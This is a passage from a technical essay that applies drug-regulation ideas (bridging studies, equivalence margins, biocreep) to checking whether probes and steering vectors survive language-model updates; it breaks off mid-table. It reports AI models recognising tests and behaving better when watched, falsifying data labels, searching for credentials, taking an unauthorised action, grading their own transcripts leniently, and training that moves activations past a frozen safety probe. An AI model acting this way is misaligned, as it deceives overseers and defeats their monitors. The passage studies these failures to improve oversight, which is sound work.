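Comparing activations could replace behavioural tests if an update changed only a model's early layers. Suppose an update changes only the first 10 of 32 layers, and the activations leaving layer 10 are the same as before at every token of every input. The remaining layers then compute the same output, and a steering vector added at layer 15 has the same effect. Most updates change layers throughout the model, though, so matching activations at one layer don't guarantee matching behaviour.

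Probes are a partial exception, because the alarm depends only on the activation and the probe's fixed weights. But if a developer has already computed the new model's activations on labelled prompts, running the old probe on them takes almost no extra work and measures its error rates directly.

### Four candidate measures

| Internal measure | What it captures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between old and new directions | Whether a property still lies along the same line | Shifts in scores, and how later layers use the direction |
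| Similarity of activations | Whether two models arrange the same inputs alike | Rotations, and any token positions left out |
| Intact weight edit | Whether training reversed the edit | Compensating changes elsewhere in the model |
| Prediction from metadata | How similar updates affected similar probes | Anything unusual about the new update |

The limits of the last two are already clear. Glass and colleagues' edits stayed in the weights even when their effect disappeared, and Duan's predictor ranks probes by risk too imprecisely to rule out failure for any one of them. The evidence on angles and activations is more mixed.

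### Similar directions with different effects

Researchers usually report the angle between two directions as its cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured this cosine for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use. They recomputed the direction at four stages of Olmo 3's training, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test.

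The direction barely moved after supervised fine-tuning. The cosines between the directions in the fine-tuned, DPO and final "Think" models were at least 0.998, which means angles of less than 4°. Their cosines with the base model's direction were only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one, or angles of about 44° and 34°.

This is encouraging for anyone carrying a probe between the later stages. It also fits Shire and Kim's results on OLMo 2, where supervised fine-tuning raised a frozen probe's false-positive rate far more than DPO did. The two studies used different models and properties, so their agreement is suggestive at most.

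The same directions had different steering effects at different stages. Heidari and colleagues added them at strengths scaled to the length of each model's activations, and an AI judge scored how clearly the answers showed awareness of being tested. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew at each stage. In the 32B model, it was highest at the base stage, fell after fine-tuning, and rose again in the Think model, although the abstract describes growth at each stage as the general pattern. In both models, the effect changed between DPO and Think even though the direction hardly changed.

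These comparisons are rough. The cosines come from one layer per model, while the steering results are the best of several layers. The scoring is also sensitive to the judge's instructions. The judge found some awareness in 3% to 6% of unsteered answers from the post-trained Olmo models when given the instructions used to score the steering results, but in 57% to 67% when given looser instructions, under which it often counted ordinary reasoning about the task.

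A large angle isn't proof of failure either. Tsatsos's probes kept their AUROC after the safety direction had rotated by up to 35°.

### Different directions with similar effects

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more honest. They planted hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and counted how often the model mentioned the hint. On Gemma-3 12B, a vector built on BBH questions also worked on MMLU questions, although its cosine similarity with the vector built on MMLU was only 0.04.

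That cosine may understate how similar the two vectors are in practice. The BBH vector is added at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10, and the layers in between could change the BBH vector into something closer to the MMLU vector.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared vectors at the same layer on a third question set, GPQA. Vectors from averaging and vectors from optimisation had similar effects, although they were almost at right angles, with cosines between -0.04 and 0.04. But the averaged vector increased mentions of the hint by only 6 percentage points on GPQA, with a 90% interval of about 9 points either way. The effects may therefore have looked similar because both vectors had little or no effect.

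On Qwen-3.5 9B, by contrast, steering had almost no effect on two of the three question sets, even though the vectors from the three sets had cosines of 0.33 to 0.46 with each other, far above the range for random directions. A re-derived vector's similarity to the old one is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it will work.

A vector's effect depended mostly on which question set the researchers applied it to. When they applied a vector from one set to another, its effect correlated at 0.97 with that of the target set's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on the set it came from. Part of the higher correlation came from shared noise, and the figure fell to 0.75 when they used separate halves of the test questions. All of these comparisons were within a single model version. If updates behave similarly, a strong result on the source model will be a poor guide to the result on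 its successor.

### Similar activations with different answers

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a common measure of similarity between activations. It calculates how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two sets of similarities. The result is 1 if the two sets match perfectly. Rotating all of one model's activations together doesn't affect CKA, because the activations keep the same positions relative to each other. So the quarter turn that disabled the toy probe earlier would leave CKA at exactly 1.

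*Represented but misread* compares base models with their post-trained versions on the simple task of deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. For OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3, CKA at the text's tokens was between 0.97 and 0.999, though the measure is biased upwards with only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. At the position where the model produces its answer, CKA was much lower, with medians between 0.65 and 0.85.

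The same contrast appeared in probes carried between base and post-trained models. Probes that averaged over the text lost at most 0.15 of separation on average, measured in spreads as before, while those that read the answer position lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. This may help explain why Duan's last-token probes did worse than Shire and Kim's, but the comparison changes both the position and the averaging.

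The models' answers changed even where the text's activations had changed little. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of Apertus's answers from 0.62 to 0.49. Halfway through the network, copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model barely changed the score (0.47), while copying those for the question after the text restored it to 0.61. In earlier layers, the text's activations did carry part of the change in Apertus, despite their high CKA.

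Post-training can also improve answers without making the information easier to detect. On the study's negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes trained on the Apertus base model separated true from false perfectly, but the model's own answers had an AUROC of about 0.27, worse than guessing. After supervised fine-tuning, both the probes and the answers were perfect. A developer who looked only at the probes would have missed the improvement in the answers.

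A small amount of training data can cause such a change. The study fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news. The examples raised the AUROC of the model's answers from about 0.42 to nearly 1 on new articles of the same kind, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.34 on short chat messages. Probes that read the text changed little.

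These experiments mostly concern a model's own answers, but one involved steering. Moving activations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements pushed the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus models towards the correct answer more than control directions did. It had no such effect on the base models. The study presents this only as a consistency check, partly because even the direction chosen to match the base models' answers had a weak effect.

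### Where the argument fails

The case for relying on an internal measure needs four premises:

1. **The intervention worked on the source model.** The original tests can establish this.
2. **The measure covers everything the intervention depends on.** This is doubtful for any single layer or position. In Apertus, the text's activations halfway through the network missed most of what had changed.
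3. **The measure is nearly the same on the successor.** This is easy to check, but nobody knows how near is near enough. A cosine of 0.998 has no fixed equivalent in lost refusals, so a developer can't derive an equivalence margin from it.
4. **The rest of the model turns the same internal state into the same behaviour as before.** Bioequivalence studies can assume this because the same people take both products. For an updated model it is often false, as the negated statements show.

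The fourth premise is the main obstacle, because measuring the internal state more precisely can't show that it holds. That requires running the rest of the model and examining its output, which is a behavioural test.

### What internal measures are good for

Internal measures can still help a developer decide what to retest first. If a probe's direction moves by 44° after one update and 4° after another, it makes sense to start with the larger change, as long as the smaller one is also tested before deployment. Duan recommends the metadata predictor for the same purpose.

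Internal comparisons are also useful after a behavioural test has failed. Suppose a steering vector has lost half its effect on the new version. If a vector re-derived on that version points in almost the same direction and has an equally small effect at the same relative strength, replacing the old one is unlikely to help, and the developer can try a different strength or layer. Copying activations between the two versions can then show where in the prompt the change arises.

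A developer could eventually validate an internal measure by recording it alongside the behavioural results for every update, then calculating a trial-level R². This would take many updates. With 12 updates and an observed R² of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.83, so the measure could be almost worthless or very good. Even a reliable result would apply only to similar interventions and updates. For example, results from light fine-tuning would be little help in judging whether the measure works for a successor trained from fresh weights.

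## Where drug-regulation assumptions fail for neural networks

All five premises of the bridging argument are harder to defend for a language model than for a drug. But some of the objections are weaker than they seem, and models are easier to test than patients in several ways.

### Complete evidence and an unchanged product

The argument depends on the original evidence being complete. Drug regulators judge this against requirements that change slowly, but tests of language models change with almost every release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks 11 categories of misaligned behaviour in coding tasks, up from six in earlier cards. It also drops two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models score too well on them. The evidence for a probe or patch that passed every test available for the source model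 may therefore be incomplete by the time the successor is released.

E5's approach of filling gaps in the evidence with extra studies also works here. A developer can list the tests needed for the successor's uses, then run those that the old evidence doesn't cover.

The argument also assumes that the product is unchanged. A molecule is the same in anyone's body, but if a model's internal coordinates have changed, the same steering vector is in effect a different intervention. So the assumption is reasonable for a successor trained further from the same weights, but not if the successor was trained from scratch or the vector or probe was re-derived.

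### Differences nobody has listed

E5 can list the factors that matter because human populations share a physiology, and doctors know roughly how much it varies, for example in how fast an enzyme works. A new model can differ from its predecessor in ways that even its developer can't explain. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Unlike in previous models, this ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that neither the architecture nor direct grading of the reasoning had caused the change, but it was still looking for the cause when it released the model.

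Old properties can also return. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model graded transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. The model was the first release since Opus 4.7 to show this bias clearly. The effect was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, but nobody could have predicted it from the releases in between.

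The bridging argument can hold without a complete list of the relevant differences. According to the FDA's text of E5, differences in how people respond to a drug may be difficult to identify without clinical studies in the new region, and knowledge of the relevant factors is expected to improve as companies compare regions. Similarly, a behavioural test on a successor model measures the combined effect of all changes, including unlisted ones.

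Behavioural testing covers only the behaviours someone chose to test. If a steering vector for refusals makes the new model less honest, a refusal benchmark won't show it. Developers should test more broadly for side effects when they know less about an update.

### One successor instead of a sampled population

Drug regulation also assumes that someone understands how the differences affect the response. Drug trials help because they sample patients from a population, so the results apply to other patients from it. A model update produces only one successor, and running 1,000 prompts on it gives a good estimate of how the intervention works on that model but provides little evidence about the next one.

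Suppose a developer has carried a patch through five similar updates, and the refusal rate changed by −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 percentage points. The developer used so many prompts each time that measurement error is negligible. All five changes are within a margin of 3 points. The average change is zero and the standard deviation is 1.58, so if the changes follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the sixth update is

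0 ± 2.78 × 1.58 × √(1 + 1/5)

or about 4.8 points either way. The patch could easily fail next time, and more prompts on the first five updates wouldn't narrow the interval. A simple count of successes has the same limit. After 12 similar updates without a failure, the chance of failure at the next one could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

A test on one successor doesn't show whether a steering vector, probe or patch will work on another. Drug trials have the same limit, which weakens this objection to bridging. A trial in Japan is meant to settle whether a drug works there, and it doesn't show how the drug will work in Brazil. Likewise, a test on a successor only has to settle the matter for that successor. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so the developer samples prompts rather than copies. The closest counterpart to a trial's patient population is the traffic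 that the model will receive.

The objection is much stronger against skipping the test. Under E5, regulators with little experience of foreign data may ask for a bridging study even for an insensitive drug. AI developers are in a similar position, because the published experiments cover too few updates of any one kind to show which interventions are insensitive.

### Averages, rare failures and attackers

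The last premise is that the bridging study's endpoint predicts the outcome that matters. Drug equivalence mostly concerns averages, but a model's safety may depend on rare failures. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 300-run test of Astra would have had a 60% chance of finding no falsified labels, and the developer might have concluded that the problem was gone.

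Even a very large test may contain few serious failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Sol and Astra, and its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the flags are independent, a rough 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. Less severe flags fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, but one category, searching for credentials such as passwords, became more common.

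Attackers create a further problem because they choose their inputs. If each attempt to get around a safeguard succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an update raises the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 0.3%. That 0.2-point increase is far inside a 2-point margin, so a large enough equivalence test would probably pass. But someone who makes 1,000 attempts now has a 95% chance of at least one success, up from 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

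Drug regulators also consider individual serious failures, not only averages. Under E5, one serious adverse event in the foreign data can be a reason for a separate safety study. The equivalent for a model is to test the new version on every serious failure found in the source model. OpenAI did something like this when it retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new attacks. The new attacks matter because attackers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. Drugs face no such opponent, so E5 offers no guidance on how to test against one.

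### Models that recognise a test

Patients may behave differently because they are in a trial, but this affects the treatment and placebo groups in much the same way, so comparing the groups largely cancels the effect. Comparing two model versions doesn't reliably cancel it, because an update can change how a model reacts to being tested.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum writer peralice (2026) gave two Claude versions a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, peralice added a line to the prompt telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

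| Model | Took the shortcut, no extra line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update seems to have reduced cheating by 46 points with the line telling the model about the test, but by only 23 points without it, so half of the apparent improvement depended on that line. The experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

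Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for the oldest. The benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. Questions chosen for one model also understated the ability of others by up to 0.08 AUROC, so a developer who wants to know whether a successor recognises tests may have to choose the questions again.

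It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

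However, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study with a similar finding and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

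Developers don't always measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the internal states of an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found some cases where the model represented the situation as a test and behaved well, and others where it represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action.

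The best available reply is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI's replay started from real tasks, but Astra's reasoning still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, the reduction in severe flags was 57%, close to the original 53%. So recognition that appeared in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, but recognition that didn't appear there could have contributed.

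Steering might also help. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when tested, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. But this is itself an intervention on activations, so a developer would have to validate it again on each new model version.

### Successors trained against the probe

A probe can also stop predicting behaviour because developers have used it to train the successor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed, both of which comply with harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored their activations, and training adjusted a LoRA adapter to lower the scores. A penalty discouraged changes to ordinary answers.

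When the probe was frozen, the training loss fell to zero, meaning the probe detected no harm. But the answers' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations for harmful and harmless answers as a group across the probe's boundary. Adding (−2, 1) to every activation in the earlier toy model has the same effect. The harmful request's score falls from 5 to 0 and the harmless one's from 0 to −5. The gap between the scores stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but both are now well below the threshold of 4.

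Updating the probe after each training step gave much better results. The probe turned by up to about 90° as it tracked the changing activations, and the models became substantially less harmful. New probes trained from scratch on the finished models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The same method raised the honesty score of a third model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. New dishonesty probes still had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. Training against a probe therefore doesn't have to destroy the information probes rely on.

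However, the less harmful models weren't necessarily more useful. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they reinterpreted the request as something harmless, gave an answer with no usable content, or produced broken text. After training, the Llama model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Counting refusals would therefore not reveal the improvement in safety, and a benchmark that counts only harmful answers would miss the broken text.

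A developer has to find out whether a probe was used to train the successor model, whereas drug regulators don't have to consider whether a population was bred to pass a blood test. If the probe was used in training, its low scores are not evidence that the successor is safe. A new probe gives better evidence, and testing the successor's behaviour directly gives better evidence than either probe.

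### How models are easier to test than patients

Both model versions can answer the same prompts. In a crossover trial, patients have to wait for one drug to wear off before they take the next. A model starts each run from the same weights, so nothing carries over as long as the tester clears any saved memory and files. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt also takes far fewer prompts than testing each version on a separate set.

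An untreated control can be unethical in a drug trial because it withholds the drug from patients, but running the new model version without its steering vector only takes more computing time. Testers can also change one detail and repeat the experiment at scale. Apollo ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified no labels. A developer can just as easily raise the steering strength until the answers become incoherent, but no doctor could raise a drug's dose that far.

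OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards because its graders and datasets change. A developer who keeps the source model can avoid this problem by rerunning it on the current tests, whereas a drug company can't repeat an old trial on the same patients in the same condition.

These advantages apply mainly to models that only produce text. An agent with real tools can do damage during a test. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Difficult hacking exercises had played a central part in the incident.

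### Whether to re-derive instead of bridging

A developer who already has suitable labels should usually fit a new probe for the new model version and use it if it does better than the old one. In Duan's experiments, new probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted probes at every training step from the same 1,500 labelled answers, so it needed no new labels after the first fit.

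Fitting a new probe may take minutes, which is a good reason not to insist on keeping the old one. But the new probe still needs evidence that it can be trusted, and gathering that takes much longer.

Labeling is part of the work. Reusing 1,500 labels was enough for a research experiment, but Alfano and colleagues used far more for their production probe. If the successor can do things that the source model couldn't, the old labels won't cover those abilities. Testing for side effects also takes work, particularly for steering vectors.

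Expert attack testing is probably the hardest part of validation to do with fewer resources. The attack tests in the probe-training experiments used only 40 harmful prompts, and the attacks weren't designed to defeat the probes. According to the paper, such tests can't establish that a model is secure. Apollo had three days to test Astra and cited the short time as another reason for caution about its results.

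A developer who repeats every test on the re-derived intervention, including the attacks, has no need for bridging. Repeating them all may be realistic for a small probe with a minor role. Otherwise, the developer is relying on old evidence that the method of deriving the intervention works. This is weaker than evidence about the same probe or vector, since one rebuild can turn out worse than another, but it can still justify a shorter set of tests. Those tests need to cover side effects and known attacks, where a rebuilt intervention is most likely to differ from the old one without anyone noticing.

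### Which ideas to keep

| Idea from drug regulation | Verdict | Use for model updates |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the old evidence is complete | Holds | Judge it by what the successor will be used for |
| Setting the margin in advance | Holds | Set one for each behaviour that matters |
| Untreated control group | Holds | Run both versions without the intervention |
| Bridging study | Holds with changes | Test every successor, with broad checks for side effects |
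| Adjusting the dose | Holds with changes | Measure side effects again at the new strength |
| Sensitivity factors | Holds with changes | Use them to decide what to test first |
| Experience with the drug class | Holds with changes | Count updates rather than prompts, and include failures |
| Equivalence on average | Holds with changes | Add tests for rare failures, each kind of harm, and attacks |
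| Skipping the study for an insensitive product | Drop | Too few results exist to identify insensitive interventions |
| Matching blood levels as proof of equal effect | Drop | Measure behaviour, or a probe's error rates, instead of internal similarity |
| Limits of 80–125% | Drop for error rates | Use a margin in percentage points |

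## Which updates need new evidence, and how small losses add up

A developer who tests every successor model still has to decide how much testing each update needs. Drug companies have a similar problem because they keep changing how they make a medicine after it is approved. Regulators sort these changes by the evidence each one requires.

### Sorting changes in advance

In the United States, the FDA classifies changes to how a drug is made by how likely they are to harm the product. A company needs the agency's approval before it sells a drug made with a major change. For a moderate change, it notifies the agency and can start selling the drug either at once or after 30 days, unless the agency objects. It lists minor changes in an annual report.

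A developer could sort model updates the same way, but it is hard to tell beforehand which ones are minor. Heavy distillation did less damage to Tsatsos's probes than small LoRA adapters did to Duan's, so a developer who sorted updates by amount of training would have tested the adapters less thoroughly.

For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can authorise changes before the company makes them, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The company has to specify three things:

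- the changes it plans to make
- how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve
- the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new submission, but a change outside the plan may need one.

A plan for a probe might cover any further fine-tuning of the same base model, but not a successor with a new architecture. After each update, the operator would use stored harmless prompts to set a new threshold, and deploy the probe only if it still caught 90% of a fixed set of harmful prompts. This 90% requirement matters more than the list of covered updates, because even routine fine-tuning can have unforeseen effects.

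### Sorting changes by their results

For drugs made in living cells, such as antibodies, the required evidence also depends on what the company finds when it compares the product before and after the change. These molecules are so complex that laboratory tests may not detect every difference in structure or function. Under the international guideline, FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the two products therefore must be "highly similar" but don't have to be identical. The company must also know enough to be confident that any remaining differences won't make the drug less safe or effective.

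Q5E covers changes to a product, not a new population as E5 does. It suits a model update if we treat the new model and its safeguards together as a changed product for the same users.

The table gives the five possible results under Q5E. The last column is an analogy.

| Result of the comparison | What follows for a drug | Example for a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Highly similar | Comparable | A probe's error rates stay within their margins in a large test |
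| Apparently similar, but the tests could miss important differences | More laboratory tests, or studies in animals or patients | Refusals look unchanged on 100 prompts |
| Small differences that experience shows to be harmless | Comparable | A probe's scores shift slightly, as they did in earlier updates that caused no harm |
| Differences that might be harmful | Studies in animals or patients, since more laboratory data probably won't settle the matter | A safety direction rotates by 40° |
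| Not highly similar | Not comparable | The successor has a new architecture |

A drug company can often stop after laboratory tests, but only if it understands how the properties it measured relate to safety and efficacy. An internal comparison alone will usually put a model update in the second or fourth row.

Q5E also says that the routine checks a company runs on each batch are generally not enough to assess a change, because they confirm ordinary quality and may miss the effects of a particular change. A result within the permitted limits can still be suspicious if it departs from the historical trend. Suppose a probe's false-positive rate has been between 0.8% and 1.2% for eight model versions, then rises to 1.9%. It would still pass a 2% limit, but the developer should find out why it rose. Under Q5E, companies generally shouldn't widen a limit after a change without good justification.

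### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers of general-purpose AI do less for some models if they can show these are as safe as an earlier one. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

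That chapter applies to the most advanced models, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text. A developer compares the new model with a *safe reference model*, one risk at a time. For cyberattacks or any other risk, the new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
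2. The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to that risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

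The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. In return, it does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months.

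These conditions barely cover interventions. The required benchmarks measure only what the model can do, and safety mitigations appear only among the "known differences". In the Mistral update that halved a frozen probe's detection rate, a developer who had not tested the probe on harmful prompts would not have known of any difference. Published failures like this might themselves count as reasonable grounds for concern, but the Code doesn't specify whether they do.

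Other parts of the Code do cover interventions. In a full risk assessment, developers must test whether their safety mitigations work, including under attack, to the extent that their case for releasing the model depends on those mitigations. They must complete a new full assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines that case. The weakness is in the shortcut, where a developer might argue that two models' safeguards are equally good because the models are similar.

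*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it has little left to do for them. But similar mitigations can affect models differently, as Siu and colleagues found with steering. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so it could add a test of safeguards to the conditions.

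### Substantially modified models in California

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

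*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report, and how it reviews its mitigations before deploying a model. A company could therefore commit to retesting its probes after every update, but the law does not specify such a test.

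This flexibility is sensible because the evidence on probes and steering vectors doesn't support a good general definition. But it also lets a developer treat each update in a long series as insubstantial on its own.

### Why equivalence doesn't carry over from one update to the next

Equivalence is not transitive. If version B is equivalent to A, and C is equivalent to B, C may still differ from A by more than the margin.

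Suppose a steering vector raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 20 percentage points, and each update preserves 90% of the remaining effect.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the vector, in points | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 11.8 |

No single update reduces the effect by more than 2 points, so each would probably pass a large enough test with a 3-point margin. But after five updates, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the effect is left.

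Drug trials have the same problem, which statisticians call *biocreep*. A new drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even if it is slightly worse than the existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, the latest could eventually be no better than a placebo even though every drug passed its trial.

Non-inferiority trials without a placebo group also depend on the *constancy assumption* that the existing drug still works as well as it did in earlier placebo-controlled trials. If an antibiotic has become useless because bacteria are now resistant to it, a new antibiotic that works "almost as well" may be useless too. Under ICH's guideline on control groups, E10, the new trial should therefore closely resemble the earlier ones, for example in its patients and endpoints. A developer who runs each model version with and without the intervention doesn't need this assumption.

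The usual remedy for biocreep is to compare every new version with the original reference. To see how much this helps, suppose each update lowers a patched model's refusal rate by 1 percentage point. The developer runs a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, 12% churn and about 7,400 prompts.

| Update | Total loss | Chance of passing against the previous version | Chance of passing against the original |
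|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 2 points | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 points | 80% | Almost 0% |
| 4 | 4 points | 80% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 5 points | 80% | Almost 0% |

If the developer compares each version only with the one before it and uses fresh prompts each time, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five updates pass despite a total loss of 5 points. Comparing each version with the original would almost certainly reveal the loss by the third update.

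This remedy may require more prompts, because models probably differ on more prompts as they move further apart. The number needed rises in proportion to churn, so if churn doubled to 24%, the developer would need about 14,800 prompts for the same power. Comparing each version with its predecessor is still useful for finding which update caused a loss, but the developer shouldn't use that comparison to decide whether the intervention passes.

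Under Q5E, manufacturers should similarly look for drift over a series of changes, and they can use material from the main clinical trials as a reference for later comparisons. The EU Code also seems to limit chains of comparisons. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full risk assessment, so a model that skipped parts of the assessment probably can't become the reference for the next model. The exception for older models is a weakness, because a developer can use one as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessment work it skipped.

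### Drift during fine-tuning

How much losses add up over several updates depends on whether the drift is steady or random. If five updates each lowered the refusal rate by 1 point, the total drop would be 5 points, but if each moved it up or down by 1 point at random, the typical net change would be about 2.2 points.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) found some of both. They trained four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or programming, then measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The table shows the results of equivalence tests with a 5-point margin for 60 combinations of model and measure.

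| Training | Equivalent | Shifted | Unclear | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.96 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 3 | 10 | 1.53 points |

Of the changes after supervised fine-tuning, 28 were in one direction, 30 were in the other and two were zero, so drift across all the measures was not mainly a loss. But some behaviours kept getting worse. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on maths, its score for following instructions was 7.39 points below the original at the first checkpoint tested and 11.83 points below at the last. A developer who compared only those two checkpoints would have measured a loss of 4.44 points, which is within the 5-point margin.

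Other behaviours, such as sycophancy in one example, got worse early and then partly recovered. Even during this recovery, the models' internal representations kept moving away from the original. A normal behavioural test score therefore doesn't mean the model has returned to its old internal state, and a frozen probe or steering vector could still be affected.

Elcock and colleagues reduced the drift by penalising changes in the model's predicted next tokens. On a finer set of 112 measurements from two models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points. It also removed some improvements, because it pulls the model back towards the original whether a change was good or bad.

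They also found some of the best evidence yet for using internal measures as a warning sign. For seven behaviours, they measured the distance between the average activations for examples of the behaviour and for its opposite. The absolute correlations between changes in this distance and changes in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, so the distance explained 32% to 90% of the variation. However, the correlation was positive for five behaviours and negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a developer would need earlier data to know whether a change in distance signals more or less of a behaviour. Several checkpoints also came from the same training run, which makes them less informative than separate updates.

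The study tracked drift within single training runs and measured the models' own behaviour. Nobody has yet published a comparable record for one probe or steering vector reused across a long series of releases.

### When the judge changes too

Many safety tests rely on an AI judge. If the developer updates the judge along with the model, the scores can change even when the answers don't.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They also measured how many of the old version's top 30% of proposals the new version replaced. Some of this turnover is due to chance, because the same version gives different scores on a second run.

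| Judge update | Average change in score | Top proposals replaced | Amount beyond chance |
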